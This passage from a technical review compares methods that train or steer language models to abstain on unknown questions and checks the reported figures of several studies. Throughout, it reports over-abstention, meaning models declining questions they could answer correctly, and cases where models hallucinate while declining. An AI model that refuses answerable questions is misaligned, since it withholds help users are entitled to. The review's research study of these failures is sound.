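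Neither column measures abstention. The TruthfulQA score comes from GPT-4, which compares each response with correct and incorrect reference answers, so it doesn't show how many known questions the model declined. The questions used to build the vector and those used to test it are two halves of the same dataset. The GSM8K figures probably come from the version of the method that defends against harmful requests, since Weng and colleagues measured side effects on that version. Telling a disguised harmful request from a school math problem is probably much easier than telling a question the model can answer from a similar one it can't.

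*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) studies a case closer to abstention, using solvable and unsolvable math problems. Steering Qwen3-4B without a gate made it give up on a large share of the problems it could have solved. A hard gate, which steers only at tokens where a probe of the model's internal knowledge gives a probability above 0.5, removed most of these false abstentions and kept the rate of correct ones high. This compares gated and ungated steering directly, but only on one kind of problem.

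### Comparing what the model says with how sure it is

A gate could also look for a mismatch between the model's wording and its actual uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single direction in the activations governs verbal uncertainty, or how hesitant an answer sounds. Verbal uncertainty correlates only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which is how much the model's possible answers differ in meaning, so a model can sound certain when its answers would vary from one attempt to the next.

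The mismatch between verbal and semantic uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. Ji and colleagues reduced confident hallucinations on short answers by about 30% on average by changing verbal uncertainty while the model ran. This is a relative reduction, so a rate of 40% would fall to about 28%. The measure counts only confident hallucinations, so some of the improvement may be wrong answers that the model now hedges. Hedging a wrong answer is better for the user than stating it confidently, but it isn't abstaining.

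The approach is attractive for transfer because semantic uncertainty is measured on the question at hand and doesn't depend on its resemblance to earlier questions. It still needs a threshold for the mismatch. It would also miss errors when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, because semantic uncertainty would be low.

### What happens to the gate on a new domain

The available evidence suggests that gating reduces most of the out-of-domain problem to setting the right threshold. This is progress because a threshold is a single number, and Lavi and colleagues' results on passages suggest that a new one often restores most of the performance. A developer would need far fewer labeled questions than Lavi and colleagues used in order to notice a serious failure. If a gate opens on 84% of known questions, a developer could estimate that rate from a sample of 50 with a standard error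 of about five percentage points.

Without labels, a developer could set the threshold so that the gate opens on a fixed share of questions. This works only if the share of unknown questions stays the same, and that share can vary as much as it did between capitals and birthplaces in PopQA. A high threshold may be safer in unfamiliar domains. If the gate then stays closed by mistake, the model hallucinates as often as it did without steering, whereas if the gate is always open, the model over-abstains as it does under constant steering.

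A new threshold can't help if the scores of known and unknown questions overlap too much, as they seem to on CREPE, or if the vector doesn't work in the new setting. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on images, steering a Qwen model raised abstention on control images from 11% to 60% under one type of prompt but by no more than 1% under another. The method would have to steer on the right questions and with the right strength.

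None of the studies described here built a gate from known and unknown factual questions on one subject, then measured over-abstention on another subject with the same threshold and strength. Hasanov and colleagues came closest, transferring fixed settings from one set of math problems to others.

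## Refusal-aware fine-tuning on unseen domains

Refusal-aware fine-tuning needs no gate, but the model learns when to decline from its training questions, and what it learns may be wrong for a new subject.

### How R-Tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed one of the first versions of the method, which later studies still use as a baseline. It has five steps:

1. Ask the pretrained model each training question once.
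2. Compare its answer with the reference answer. Questions it got right form the certain set, and the rest form the uncertain set.
3. Write a training example for every question. Each contains the reference answer and the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
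4. Fine-tune the model on these examples with ordinary SFT.
5. For a new question, let the model answer, add the same prompt, and see whether it continues with "sure" or "unsure".

Step 2 relies on a single attempt, so luck affects the labels. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a random guess puts the question in the certain set a quarter of the time. Step 3 also trains the model on correct answers to questions it got wrong, which teaches it new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* showed that this can damage the model's existing knowledge.

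The resulting model answers every question and then states how sure it is, so it flags doubtful answers but doesn't abstain. To train a variant that abstains, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown".

### What average precision measures

Zhang and colleagues mostly report average precision (AP), which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. To calculate it, they rank all the answers from most to least confident, using a mix of the answer's probability and the probability of "sure". Let *P*(*k*) be the share of the *k* most confident answers that are correct, and *R*(*k*) the share of all correct answers that are among those *k*. Then

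AP = Σ *P*(*k*)·(*R*(*k*) − *R*(*k*−1)).

*R*(*k*) rises only when the *k*-th answer is correct, so AP is the average of *P*(*k*) over the positions of the correct answers. Suppose a model gives five answers, three of them correct. If the correct ones rank first, second and fourth, AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 92%. If they rank third, fourth and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3, or 48%. Accuracy is 60% in both cases.

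An AP score can't be compared with a hallucination rate because AP doesn't measure whether a model abstains. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions right and ranks those 10 first. Its AP is 100% whether it declines the other 90 and never hallucinates, or answers them and hallucinates on all 90. AP also depends on accuracy, since a model that ranks its answers at random gets an AP roughly equal to its accuracy. A higher AP may mean that the model answers more questions correctly, not that it is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

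AP also does not measure how many questions a model declines. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical models that both have an AP of 100%, although one answers every question correctly and the other answers half of them correctly and declines the rest.

### R-Tuning on unseen subjects

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on new subjects by splitting two datasets. ParaRel has 31 domains, each a type of fact, such as a person's citizenship. They used 15 for training and in-domain testing and kept the other 16 for out-of-domain testing. They split the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam dataset, in the same way. They also ran an experiment in which they trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on a sixth, HaluEval.

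The table gives the AP scores for R-Tuning, followed by those for ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers.

| Test | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, seen domains | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, unseen domains | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, seen subjects | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, unseen subjects | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |
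| HaluEval, after mixed training | 73.9 / 72.1 | 77.2 / 76.2 | 80.4 / 75.7 |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons on unseen domains and subjects, but the advantage was large only for the 13B model. Part of that model's 13-point lead on ParaRel arises because ordinary fine-tuning did much worse with it than with the 7B model. The two larger models also scored higher on unseen MMLU subjects than on seen ones, probably because the unseen subjects were easier. Before tuning, the 13B model answered 47.6% of the unseen questions correctly and 41.4% of the seen ones.

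Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task and improves with training on several tasks. The main evidence is a gain of 1.0 to 4.6 points on HaluEval. HaluEval's format was not new, since its questions come with a passage, as do those of HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets. The mixed training also didn't help on every dataset it included. For the 7B model, ordinary fine-tuning beat R-Tuning by about 10 points on both MMLU and WiCE, a dataset about whether evidence supports a claim.

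Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on three sets of questions that have no answer, including questions about invented concepts. The tuned models refused 87% to 99% of them, compared with 2% to 28% for the untreated models. These tests don't measure over-abstention because the researchers left out answerable questions, although one of the datasets, SelfAware, contains 2,337.

### How many correct answers the model loses

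The results are clearer for the variant that abstains, because Zhang and colleagues report what share of the questions it answered and what share of those answers were correct. Multiplying the two, as shown below for ParaRel, gives the share of all questions that it answered correctly.

| Model and domains | Correct, untreated | Correct, tuned | Wrong, tuned | Declined, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
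| OpenLLaMA-3B, seen | 36.2% | 37.0% | 7.7% | 55.4% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, unseen | 30.2% | 18.0% | 22.8% | 59.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, seen | 37.8% | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, unseen | 34.4% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA-13B, seen | 41.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA-13B, unseen | 34.5% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

On seen domains, tuning removed most of the wrong answers with almost no loss of correct ones. Most of this benefit carried over to unseen domains, but there the models also abstained far too often, giving 33% to 43% fewer correct answers. This may be because the models partly learned which types of fact they tend to know, which would help on new questions of the same types but not on new types.

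The pattern was different on MMLU. The 13B model's share of correct answers fell from 41.4% to 24.4% on seen subjects and from 47.6% to 32.5% on unseen ones, so the drop was no larger on unseen subjects. The smaller models declined most questions. On unseen subjects, the 7B model answered only 13% and the 3B model answered 2%, with about the accuracy of random guessing. With the same method, the 7B model refused at least 97% of the questions in each of the three unanswerable sets, but that is much less impressive given that it also declined 87% of ordinary exam questions on unseen subjects.

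### A contrary result

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. They compared 14 ways of making a model abstain, including a version of refusal-aware fine-tuning that replaces each wrong answer with an abstention. Their main measure is abstain accuracy, the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or declined when it would have got them wrong.

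Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked well when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. With ChatGPT on HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, it had the highest abstain accuracy of any method they tested, at 75.1%. By calculation from their other scores, the tuned model declined about 62% of the questions it would have got wrong and 18% of those it would have got right. But abstain accuracy transferred poorly when they trained on one dataset or model and tested on another.

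The method could also fail when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Questions in Knowledge Crosswords require several connected facts, and they are so hard that the model should abstain on most of them. After training on a sample of these questions, mostly with abstention as the target, the model abstained on every test question.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of data and different measures. Two halves of MMLU have the same format, whereas Feng and colleagues' datasets range from exam questions to identifying propaganda techniques in long articles. AP measures how well a model ranks its answers, regardless of the cutoff at which it abstains, while abstain accuracy depends on that cutoff. A model could therefore rank its answers well on a new dataset and still abstain far too often or too rarely, just as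 Lavi and colleagues' directions often transferred better than their thresholds. This would fit both results, though neither study tested it. Unlike a gate, the tuned model has no separate threshold that a developer could correct.

### Why tuned models decline too much

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why models abstain too often after refusal-aware fine-tuning. They cite earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which this fine-tuning cut accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions.

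The first reason, which they call static conflict, is that similar questions can receive opposite labels. Suppose a model correctly guesses one obscure footballer's birthplace but gets another's wrong. The questions look nearly the same to the model, but it is trained to answer one and decline the other. If it can't tell such questions apart, it may learn to decline both.

Zhu and colleagues matched each unknown question to the known question with the most similar activation. In several combinations of model and dataset, the cosine similarity was above 0.97 for a substantial share of the unknown questions.

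They also offer a mathematical explanation, that a small change in the activation can abruptly change whether the answer is correct but changes the model's certainty only gradually. However, the probability of a correct answer also changes gradually. A simpler explanation is that correctness depends on facts outside the model, so two questions can produce almost identical activations even though the model's guess happens to be right for one and wrong for the other.

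The second reason, dynamic conflict, is that the model's knowledge changes during training, while the labels reflect what it knew beforehand. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, then retested it. On MMLU, its correctness score rose on 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5. If the model can now answer some of these questions, the "I don't know" labels train it to decline them anyway.

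The 69% figure probably overstates the problem. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability of the right option, so even a tiny increase counts. For TriviaQA, the score is the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, and according to the counts in the paper's appendix, it rose on only 12% to 23% of the questions that started below 0.5. A higher score also doesn't mean the model has learned the answer.

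Their method, CRaFT, addresses both conflicts by leaving questions out of the training data. It discards unknown questions whose scores rose in the trial run. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers. This makes the two groups easier to separate, but it also leaves out questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and users are least likely to notice these confident hallucinations.

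The share of abstentions in the training data may also matter. Zhu and colleagues used four unknown questions for every known one in all their refusal-aware training, so "I don't know" was the target for 80% of the examples. They didn't vary this ratio in their main experiments.

### Testing on another dataset

Zhu and colleagues tested each model on a dataset it had not been fine-tuned on. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, for models trained on MMLU, and Natural Questions, which has no answer options, for models trained on TriviaQA.

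They score each model by comparing it with its untreated version:

score = correct − wrong × (untreated correct ÷ untreated wrong).

A model that declined questions at random would lose the same proportion of its correct and wrong answers and score 0. A positive score means that the model lost a larger proportion of its wrong answers than of its correct ones. The results below for Llama-3-8B-Instruct give the shares of correct and wrong answers, then the score.

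| Method | ARC-Challenge | Score | Natural Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80.6% / 19.5% | 0 | 40.3% / 59.7% | 0 |
| Prompt to decline if unsure | 65.3% / 14.4% | 5.6 | 31.1% / 38.6% | 5.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.3% / 19.7% | −1.3 | 21.0% / 48.5% | −11.7 |
| Standard refusal-aware fine-tuning | 79.4% / 16.2% | 12.2 | 17.2% / 25.6% | −0.1 |
| CRaFT | 74.1% / 12.7% | 21.4 | 19.0% / 27.5% | 0.4 |

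Standard refusal-aware fine-tuning and CRaFT both clearly transferred to ARC-Challenge. On Natural Questions, the standard method did no better than declining at random. The model declined 57% of the questions, with equal shares of those it would have answered correctly and those it would have answered incorrectly. The same model had scored 18.8 on held-out TriviaQA questions, so an in-domain test would not have revealed this failure. CRaFT hardly improved on the standard method, and telling the untreated model to decline if it didn't know the answer worked better than either.

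The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were better. On Natural Questions, CRaFT scored 6.5, compared with 4.7 for standard refusal-aware fine-tuning and 4.8 for the prompt. It is unclear why the newer model did worse.

Over-abstention is only one cause of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on TriviaQA with no abstentions in the training data also roughly halved its share of correct answers on Natural Questions, so fine-tuning on one dataset can make a model worse at another even without abstention training.

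### Choosing a reward for abstention

Reinforcement learning lets the developer directly set the penalty for a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues compared steering with SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward *r* for "I don't know". Like Kalai and colleagues' confidence target, *r* determines how sure the model should be before it answers. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so abstaining is better whenever *p* is below (1 + *r*)/2.

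Two small models were trained on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The table gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward *r* | Abstain if *p* is below | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
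| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At −0.5, neither model ever abstained, as the formula predicts, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. As the reward for abstaining rose, Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining within a narrow range. Without the option to abstain, it had answered only 46.8% of the questions correctly, so at a reward of 0.3 it scored better by declining every question than by answering every question. Qwen3 changed more gradually. At 0.3, its rates of wrong and correct answers were both about 17 percentage points lower than those of the untreated model with the same option. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Each test used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

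On Hendrycks MATH, which has no answer options, Granite never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25. Before training, it had declined only 0.03% of the questions, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reward. To get around this, Jha and colleagues first used SFT to teach the model to say "I don't know". When they used this response for a random 30% of the training questions, the final model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, down from about 50% each.

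When the researchers instead trained the model to abstain on the questions it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, the final model answered 21.3% of questions correctly and 33.7% incorrectly. It had lost a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones, which is worse than declining at random. The researchers think that too many abstentions in the SFT stage, after which the model declined about 60% of questions, caused damage that reinforcement learning couldn't repair. This resembles the failure on Knowledge Crosswords.

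Jha and colleagues report no result for a model trained on one dataset and tested on the other. In principle, a rule such as "abstain below 65%" could apply to any subject, since it depends only on the probability of being right. But it would transfer only if the model could judge that probability on subjects it hadn't trained on.

### Reinforcement learning on unseen benchmarks

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) includes tests on unseen datasets. The questions in those datasets call for abstention because they lack a needed detail, contain a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. Success on them therefore doesn't show that a model can recognize when it hasn't learned a fact.

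They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT on 4,600 worked examples from datasets in AbstentionBench, the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. They then trained it with GRPO on math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On answerable problems, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. On unanswerable problems, an abstention earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. A second language model judged the explanations.

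The table compares the original and trained models on Liang and colleagues' own test, which draws on the same sources as the training data, and on two benchmarks they say the model never saw in training.

| Test | Accuracy, answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test | 48.8% → 57.2% | 18.8% → 20.4% | 9.4% → 68.1% |
| Abstain-QA | 52.9% → 53.3% | 15.3% → 16.8% | 30.0% → 40.1% |
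| SelfAware | not reported | not reported | 82.3% → 91.4% |

The trained model declined more unanswerable questions on both unseen benchmarks, but the gain was only 10 points on Abstain-QA and 9 on SelfAware, compared with 59 on Liang and colleagues' own test. Its *d*′, which measures how well a model separates answerable from unanswerable questions, rose from −0.4 to 1.3 on their own test but only from 0.5 to 0.7 on Abstain-QA. Over-abstention rose by only 1.5 points on Abstain-QA, and accuracy didn't fall. SelfAware is weak evidence about selectivity, because they report only its unanswerable questions and the original model already declined most of those.

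On the paper's own test, penalizing the model for declining answerable questions raised its accuracy but made it decline fewer unanswerable ones. Without the penalty, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions and 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy was 46.1%. With the full penalty, it declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and 20.4% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy was 57.2%.

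Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy and almost never declined an answerable question. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with the same kind of training without unanswerable questions.

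## Steering trained into the weights, tested against SFT, DPO and GRPO

Fine-tuning can teach a model to produce the activations that a steering vector would have given it, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the two. CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), which Yang and colleagues at Meta published in October 2025 and revised in December, works this way. They trained models on trivia questions with CASAL, SFT, DPO and GRPO, then tested them on a dataset not used in training. Few other studies test a steering-based method and ordinary fine-tuning on the same held-out dataset.

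### One layer with two opposite targets

CASAL has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question, and keep it only if at least seven are right (known) or at least seven are wrong (unknown).
2. At a chosen layer, compute the difference in means *v* between the two sets. The opposite vector, −*v*, points from unknown to known.
3. Give every training question a target activation. For an unknown question with activation *x* the target is *x* + *c*·*v*, and for a known one it is *x* − *c*·*v*, where *c* is the strength.
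4. Copy one part of the chosen layer's weights and train the copy until the layer's output comes close to the targets. All other weights stay as they were.
5. Put the trained weights back into the model.

The trained weights are in the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token's activation separately. Yang and colleagues tried training the block's input weights, its output weights or both, and found no significant difference.

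If *x̂* is the layer's output during training, the training minimizes

loss = average of ‖*x* + *c*·*v* − *x̂*‖² over unknown questions + average of ‖*x* − *c*·*v* − *x̂*‖² over known questions.

The labels from step 1 determine each question's target in the loss. At test time the model needs no labels, added vector or extra computation. It is fine-tuned like the models in the previous section, except that its training target is a steered activation instead of a written answer.

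The loss also shows how CASAL differs from adding a vector to every question. Suppose the layer learned to add the same push δ to everything. The loss would be 2*c*²‖*v*‖² + 2‖δ‖², which is smallest when δ is zero. A constant push therefore can't help, and the layer has to treat known and unknown questions differently. If the activation suggests that a question is unknown with probability *p* (counting the two sets as equally common), the push that minimizes the expected loss is

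δ = (2*p* − 1)·*c*·*v*.

At a strength of 4, a question that is 90% likely to be unknown gets a push of 3.2*v* toward abstaining. A question at 50% gets no push, and one at 20% gets a push of 2.4*v* toward answering.

CASAL combines a graded gate and a vector in one set of weights, so it has a gate's problems in a new domain. If the layer misclassifies a known question as unknown, it pushes the model to decline. If it misclassifies an unknown question as known, it pushes the model to answer, whereas the gates described earlier would stay closed and leave the model alone.

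### Choosing the strength

For the text experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues trained layer 16 of 32 with a strength of 4, for three passes through the data. They chose the layer by adding the vectors at different layers without training and looking for a low hallucination rate on unknown questions and high accuracy on known ones. This rule is better than one that rewards only abstention.

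They then repeated the training at several strengths. Strengths of 4 and 5 reduced hallucinations more than weaker ones, with diminishing returns beyond the middle layers. Moderate strengths kept refusals of known questions close to the untreated rate. At inference, by contrast, abstention and over-abstention tend to rise together as strength increases. In CASAL, a higher strength moves the targets for known questions further toward answering. If the layer reached its targets exactly, the distance between the two groups' averages would grow from ‖*v*‖ to (1 + 2*c*)·‖*v*‖, which is nine times the original distance at a strength of 4.

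The strength sets the targets, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, affects how close the layer gets to them. At the highest rate tested, hallucinations stayed high and refusals jumped at some layers, while at the lowest rates the model hardly changed. The appendix reports these searches without naming the dataset, so the developers may have tuned the settings on the same kind of questions they tested on. But they did use one layer and one strength for all the text experiments.

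Yang and colleagues argue that CASAL teaches the model a clearer boundary between what it knows and doesn't know. Their evidence is that known and unknown activations became more separate during training, and that hallucinations fell as separation increased (*R*² = 0.945). But the loss directly rewards separation, so any successful training run would show it. The close fit doesn't establish that the boundary holds for questions unlike those in training.

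### The three comparison methods

For SFT and DPO, Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added throughout the network. The SFT examples included responses flagged by a search for refusal phrases. In the appendix, the researchers call the refusal score "steering-derived", which suggests that the steered model wrote at least some of these responses.

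The description of the DPO data can't be quite right. In every pair it describes, the preferred response answers the question and the rejected one declines, which would train the model to abstain less. Since DPO reduced hallucinations, the preferred response for unknown questions was presumably the one that declined.

The appendix doesn't state the reward used for GRPO. Jha and colleagues found that a small change in the reward for "I don't know" could take a model from almost never abstaining to always abstaining, so the GRPO result may depend as much on the reward as on the method. The appendix lists a single learning rate for SFT and DPO, whereas CASAL's settings came from several searches.

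### From trivia to Wikipedia entities

The widest test of transfer used TriviaQA questions for training and the entity dataset of Ferrando and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues call EntityQA, for testing.

To combine the hallucination rate and the refusals of known questions, one can calculate

score = 100 − hallucination rate − refusals of known questions.

Yang and colleagues count every response to an unknown question as either an abstention or a hallucination, so the score equals the abstention rate on unknown questions minus over-abstention. The score is 0 for a model that refuses everything, never abstains, or declines questions at random. The table adds *d*′, which measures how well a model distinguishes known from unknown questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

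| Method | Hallucination rate | Known questions refused | Score | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50.7% | 12.9% | 36.4 | 1.1 |
| SFT | 23.1% | 29.8% | 47.1 | 1.3 |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 59.7 | 1.7 |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 69.9 | 2.1 |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 74.5 | 2.3 |

CASAL did best on both rates, with a large lead over SFT (27 points) and DPO (15 points). SFT more than halved the hallucination rate but more than doubled refusals of known questions. Its *d*′ barely rose, so most of the change came from declining more questions of any kind. A constant steering vector tends to produce the same pattern.

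CASAL's lead over GRPO is only 4.6 points. CASAL's two rates have margins of about 1.7 and 1.6 points. If these are standard errors and GRPO's are similar, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the lead. Training GRPO with a different reward might also have changed which method scored higher.

Oddly, CASAL did better on the new dataset, EntityQA, than on its own training data, where its hallucination rate was 28.8% and its score 61.9. EntityQA's unknown questions may be easier to recognize because they are mostly about obscure songs, films, cities and players, so an unfamiliar name is a strong clue. A trivia question can mention only familiar things and still have an answer the model doesn't know. Unknown questions make up 86% of EntityQA and 22% of TriviaQA. That difference can't by itself change the score, which uses rates within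 the known and unknown groups, but it shows how much more obscure EntityQA's entities are.

### Smaller changes of data

Two other tests each use a single dataset. Yang and colleagues trained on the part of TriviaQA with evidence from Wikipedia and tested on the part with evidence from the web. They also trained on one group of PopQA questions and tested on another. The table gives CASAL's results on the held-out questions before and after training.

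| Trained on → tested on | Hallucination rate | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA Wikipedia → web | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% | 41.3 → 55.9 |
| PopQA group 1 → group 2 | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% | 7.5 → 57.5 |
| TriviaQA → EntityQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 12.9% → 13.8% | 95.8% → 95.8% | 36.4 → 74.5 |

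The score improved least in the move from Wikipedia to web questions, although this looks like the mildest change because both sets are trivia. On the Wikipedia questions used for training, the score rose from 42.7 to 71.3, and the gain on the web questions was about half as large. The paper's text slightly overstates the web result by giving the accuracy after training as 92.0%, which is the figure for the Wikipedia questions. On the web questions, accuracy fell to 90.1%.

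The PopQA test probably involves almost no change of subject. Before training, the two groups had nearly the same hallucination rate (74.9% and 74.4%), refusal rate (19.0% and 18.2%) and accuracy (90.8% and 91.1%). PopQA's categories, such as capitals and birthplaces, differ far more than that, so the groups look like two samples of the same mix. The 51-point fall in the hallucination rate is impressive, but it is weak evidence about performance on new domains.

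CASAL's advantage over the other methods is also much smaller on PopQA. The next table gives the refusal rate and then the accuracy on known questions from a separate comparison. Each model in that comparison was presumably tested on the dataset it was trained on.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 18.2% / 91.1% | 7.9% / 95.8% | 8.9% / 88.6% |
| SFT | 20.3% / 82.9% | 10.0% / 92.5% | 11.1% / 85.8% |
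| DPO | 21.8% / 90.3% | 14.4% / 95.3% | 17.7% / 89.8% |
| CASAL | 19.9% / 85.1% | 7.3% / 95.3% | 6.8% / 89.9% |

On PopQA, the refusal rates of the three trained models are within 2 points of one another. If their hallucination rates were equal, their scores would differ by at most 2 points, compared with up to 11 points on EntityQA. DPO also kept 5 points more accuracy than CASAL.

The score doesn't reflect this loss of accuracy. In the first section's table, the damaged model, which answers many known questions wrongly, would score 78 and the selective model only 70. CASAL's PopQA result has some of this problem. On the held-out group, its accuracy fell by 6.8 points but its refusals of known questions rose by only 0.9 points, so most of the lost correct answers became either wrong answers or refusals that the phrase search didn't catch.

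### Figures that don't match

The untreated row in the EntityQA test is probably wrong. Its hallucination rate (50.74%) and accuracy (95.82%) are identical to the untreated model's on the web part of TriviaQA, which is unlikely for two such different datasets. Only the refusal rates differ, at 12.9% on EntityQA and 7.9% on TriviaQA. In the separate comparison above, the untreated model has an accuracy of 88.6% and a refusal rate of 8.9% on EntityQA.

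The most likely explanation is a copying error, which undermines the claim that CASAL reduced hallucinations on the unseen dataset "from 50.7% to 11.7%" and makes the untreated score of 36.4 and its *d*′ unreliable. The ranking of the four trained models doesn't depend on that row, but there is some reason to doubt the accuracy column too. That column lists CASAL at 95.8% on EntityQA after training on trivia, about 6 points higher than in the separate comparison. It would be surprising if training on a different dataset gave better accuracy than training on the same one.

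The training rows contain another discrepancy. After CASAL training, the hallucination rate on the TriviaQA training questions is 20.5% in one transfer test and 28.8% in the other. The two tests seem to use the same questions, because the untreated model has identical figures on them in both (48.2% hallucinations, 9.1% refusals and 94.2% accuracy). The gap of 8 points is larger than CASAL's lead over GRPO. The stated margins are about 1.5 points, so the gap must come from something they don't cover, such as a different training run or setting.

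### Borderline questions

The figures above leave out the questions that are hardest to judge. Each rate covers only known or only unknown questions, and a question that the model answers correctly four, five or six times in ten counts as neither.

These questions make up only 3% of EntityQA (4,696 questions), 5% of PopQA and 7% of TriviaQA (10,278 questions). But EntityQA has only 16,932 known questions, so adding the borderline ones would enlarge that group by 28%. If users also wanted answers to the borderline questions and CASAL declined half of them, its over-abstention on the combined group would be about 22% instead of 14%. The 50% is an assumption, but a model is more likely to decline a question when it is unsure of the answer than when it always answers correctly.

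One appendix experiment gives partial reassurance. Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with thresholds from three to eight correct answers out of ten. In their algorithm, a question counts as known if it reaches the threshold, and only questions below it can count as unknown. With a threshold of five or lower, every question is therefore classified as known or unknown. Accuracy on known questions stayed above 77% and the hallucination rate below 8% at every threshold.

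CASAL still worked when borderline questions were included, but no refusal rates are reported for those questions. The experiment was probably in-domain, since its hallucination rates are lower than any in the held-out tests.

### What the phrase search counts as a refusal

The phrase list used to measure refusal rates can count a good answer as a refusal, and it seems to have done so for the untreated model on PopQA. On EntityQA, CASAL's refusal rate on known questions and its accuracy on them add up to 109.6%. If both figures are right, at least 9.6% of the responses to known questions were counted as both refusals and correct answers. That is more than two thirds of the responses counted as refusals.

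The list can also miss real refusals. The appendix prints ten responses from the CASAL-trained model to each of four unknown questions. Nearly all of them decline, typically with "I am unable to verify" or "I couldn't find any information", but only ten of the 40 contain a phrase from the printed list. The list includes "do not have" but not "don't have", and "unable to identify" but not "unable to verify". The model declined in all ten responses to a question about Father Jean Bernard's religion, and the list matches none of them.

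Yang and colleagues must have used a different or longer list for unknown questions, because otherwise CASAL's hallucination rate could not be as low as 11.7%. But they present the printed list as the one for known questions, so if CASAL declined a known question in its usual wording, the response might not count as a refusal. This could put SFT at a disadvantage, because if Yang and colleagues filtered its training examples with the same list, the SFT model learned to refuse in words that match the list.

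Accuracy limits how large this effect can be, because a response that only declines usually won't contain the right answer. After CASAL training, at most about 10% of known web questions and 16% of known PopQA questions got a response without the right answer, regardless of what the phrase search found. The same check on SFT, DPO and GRPO would show whether CASAL really refuses less often on EntityQA.

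Some of the sample responses also invent facts while declining. When asked about the genre of the song "I Wanna Be A Hippy", the model said in several responses that it couldn't find the song, and three of the ten responses credited it to Technotronic instead of Technohead.

### Side effects, cost and other models

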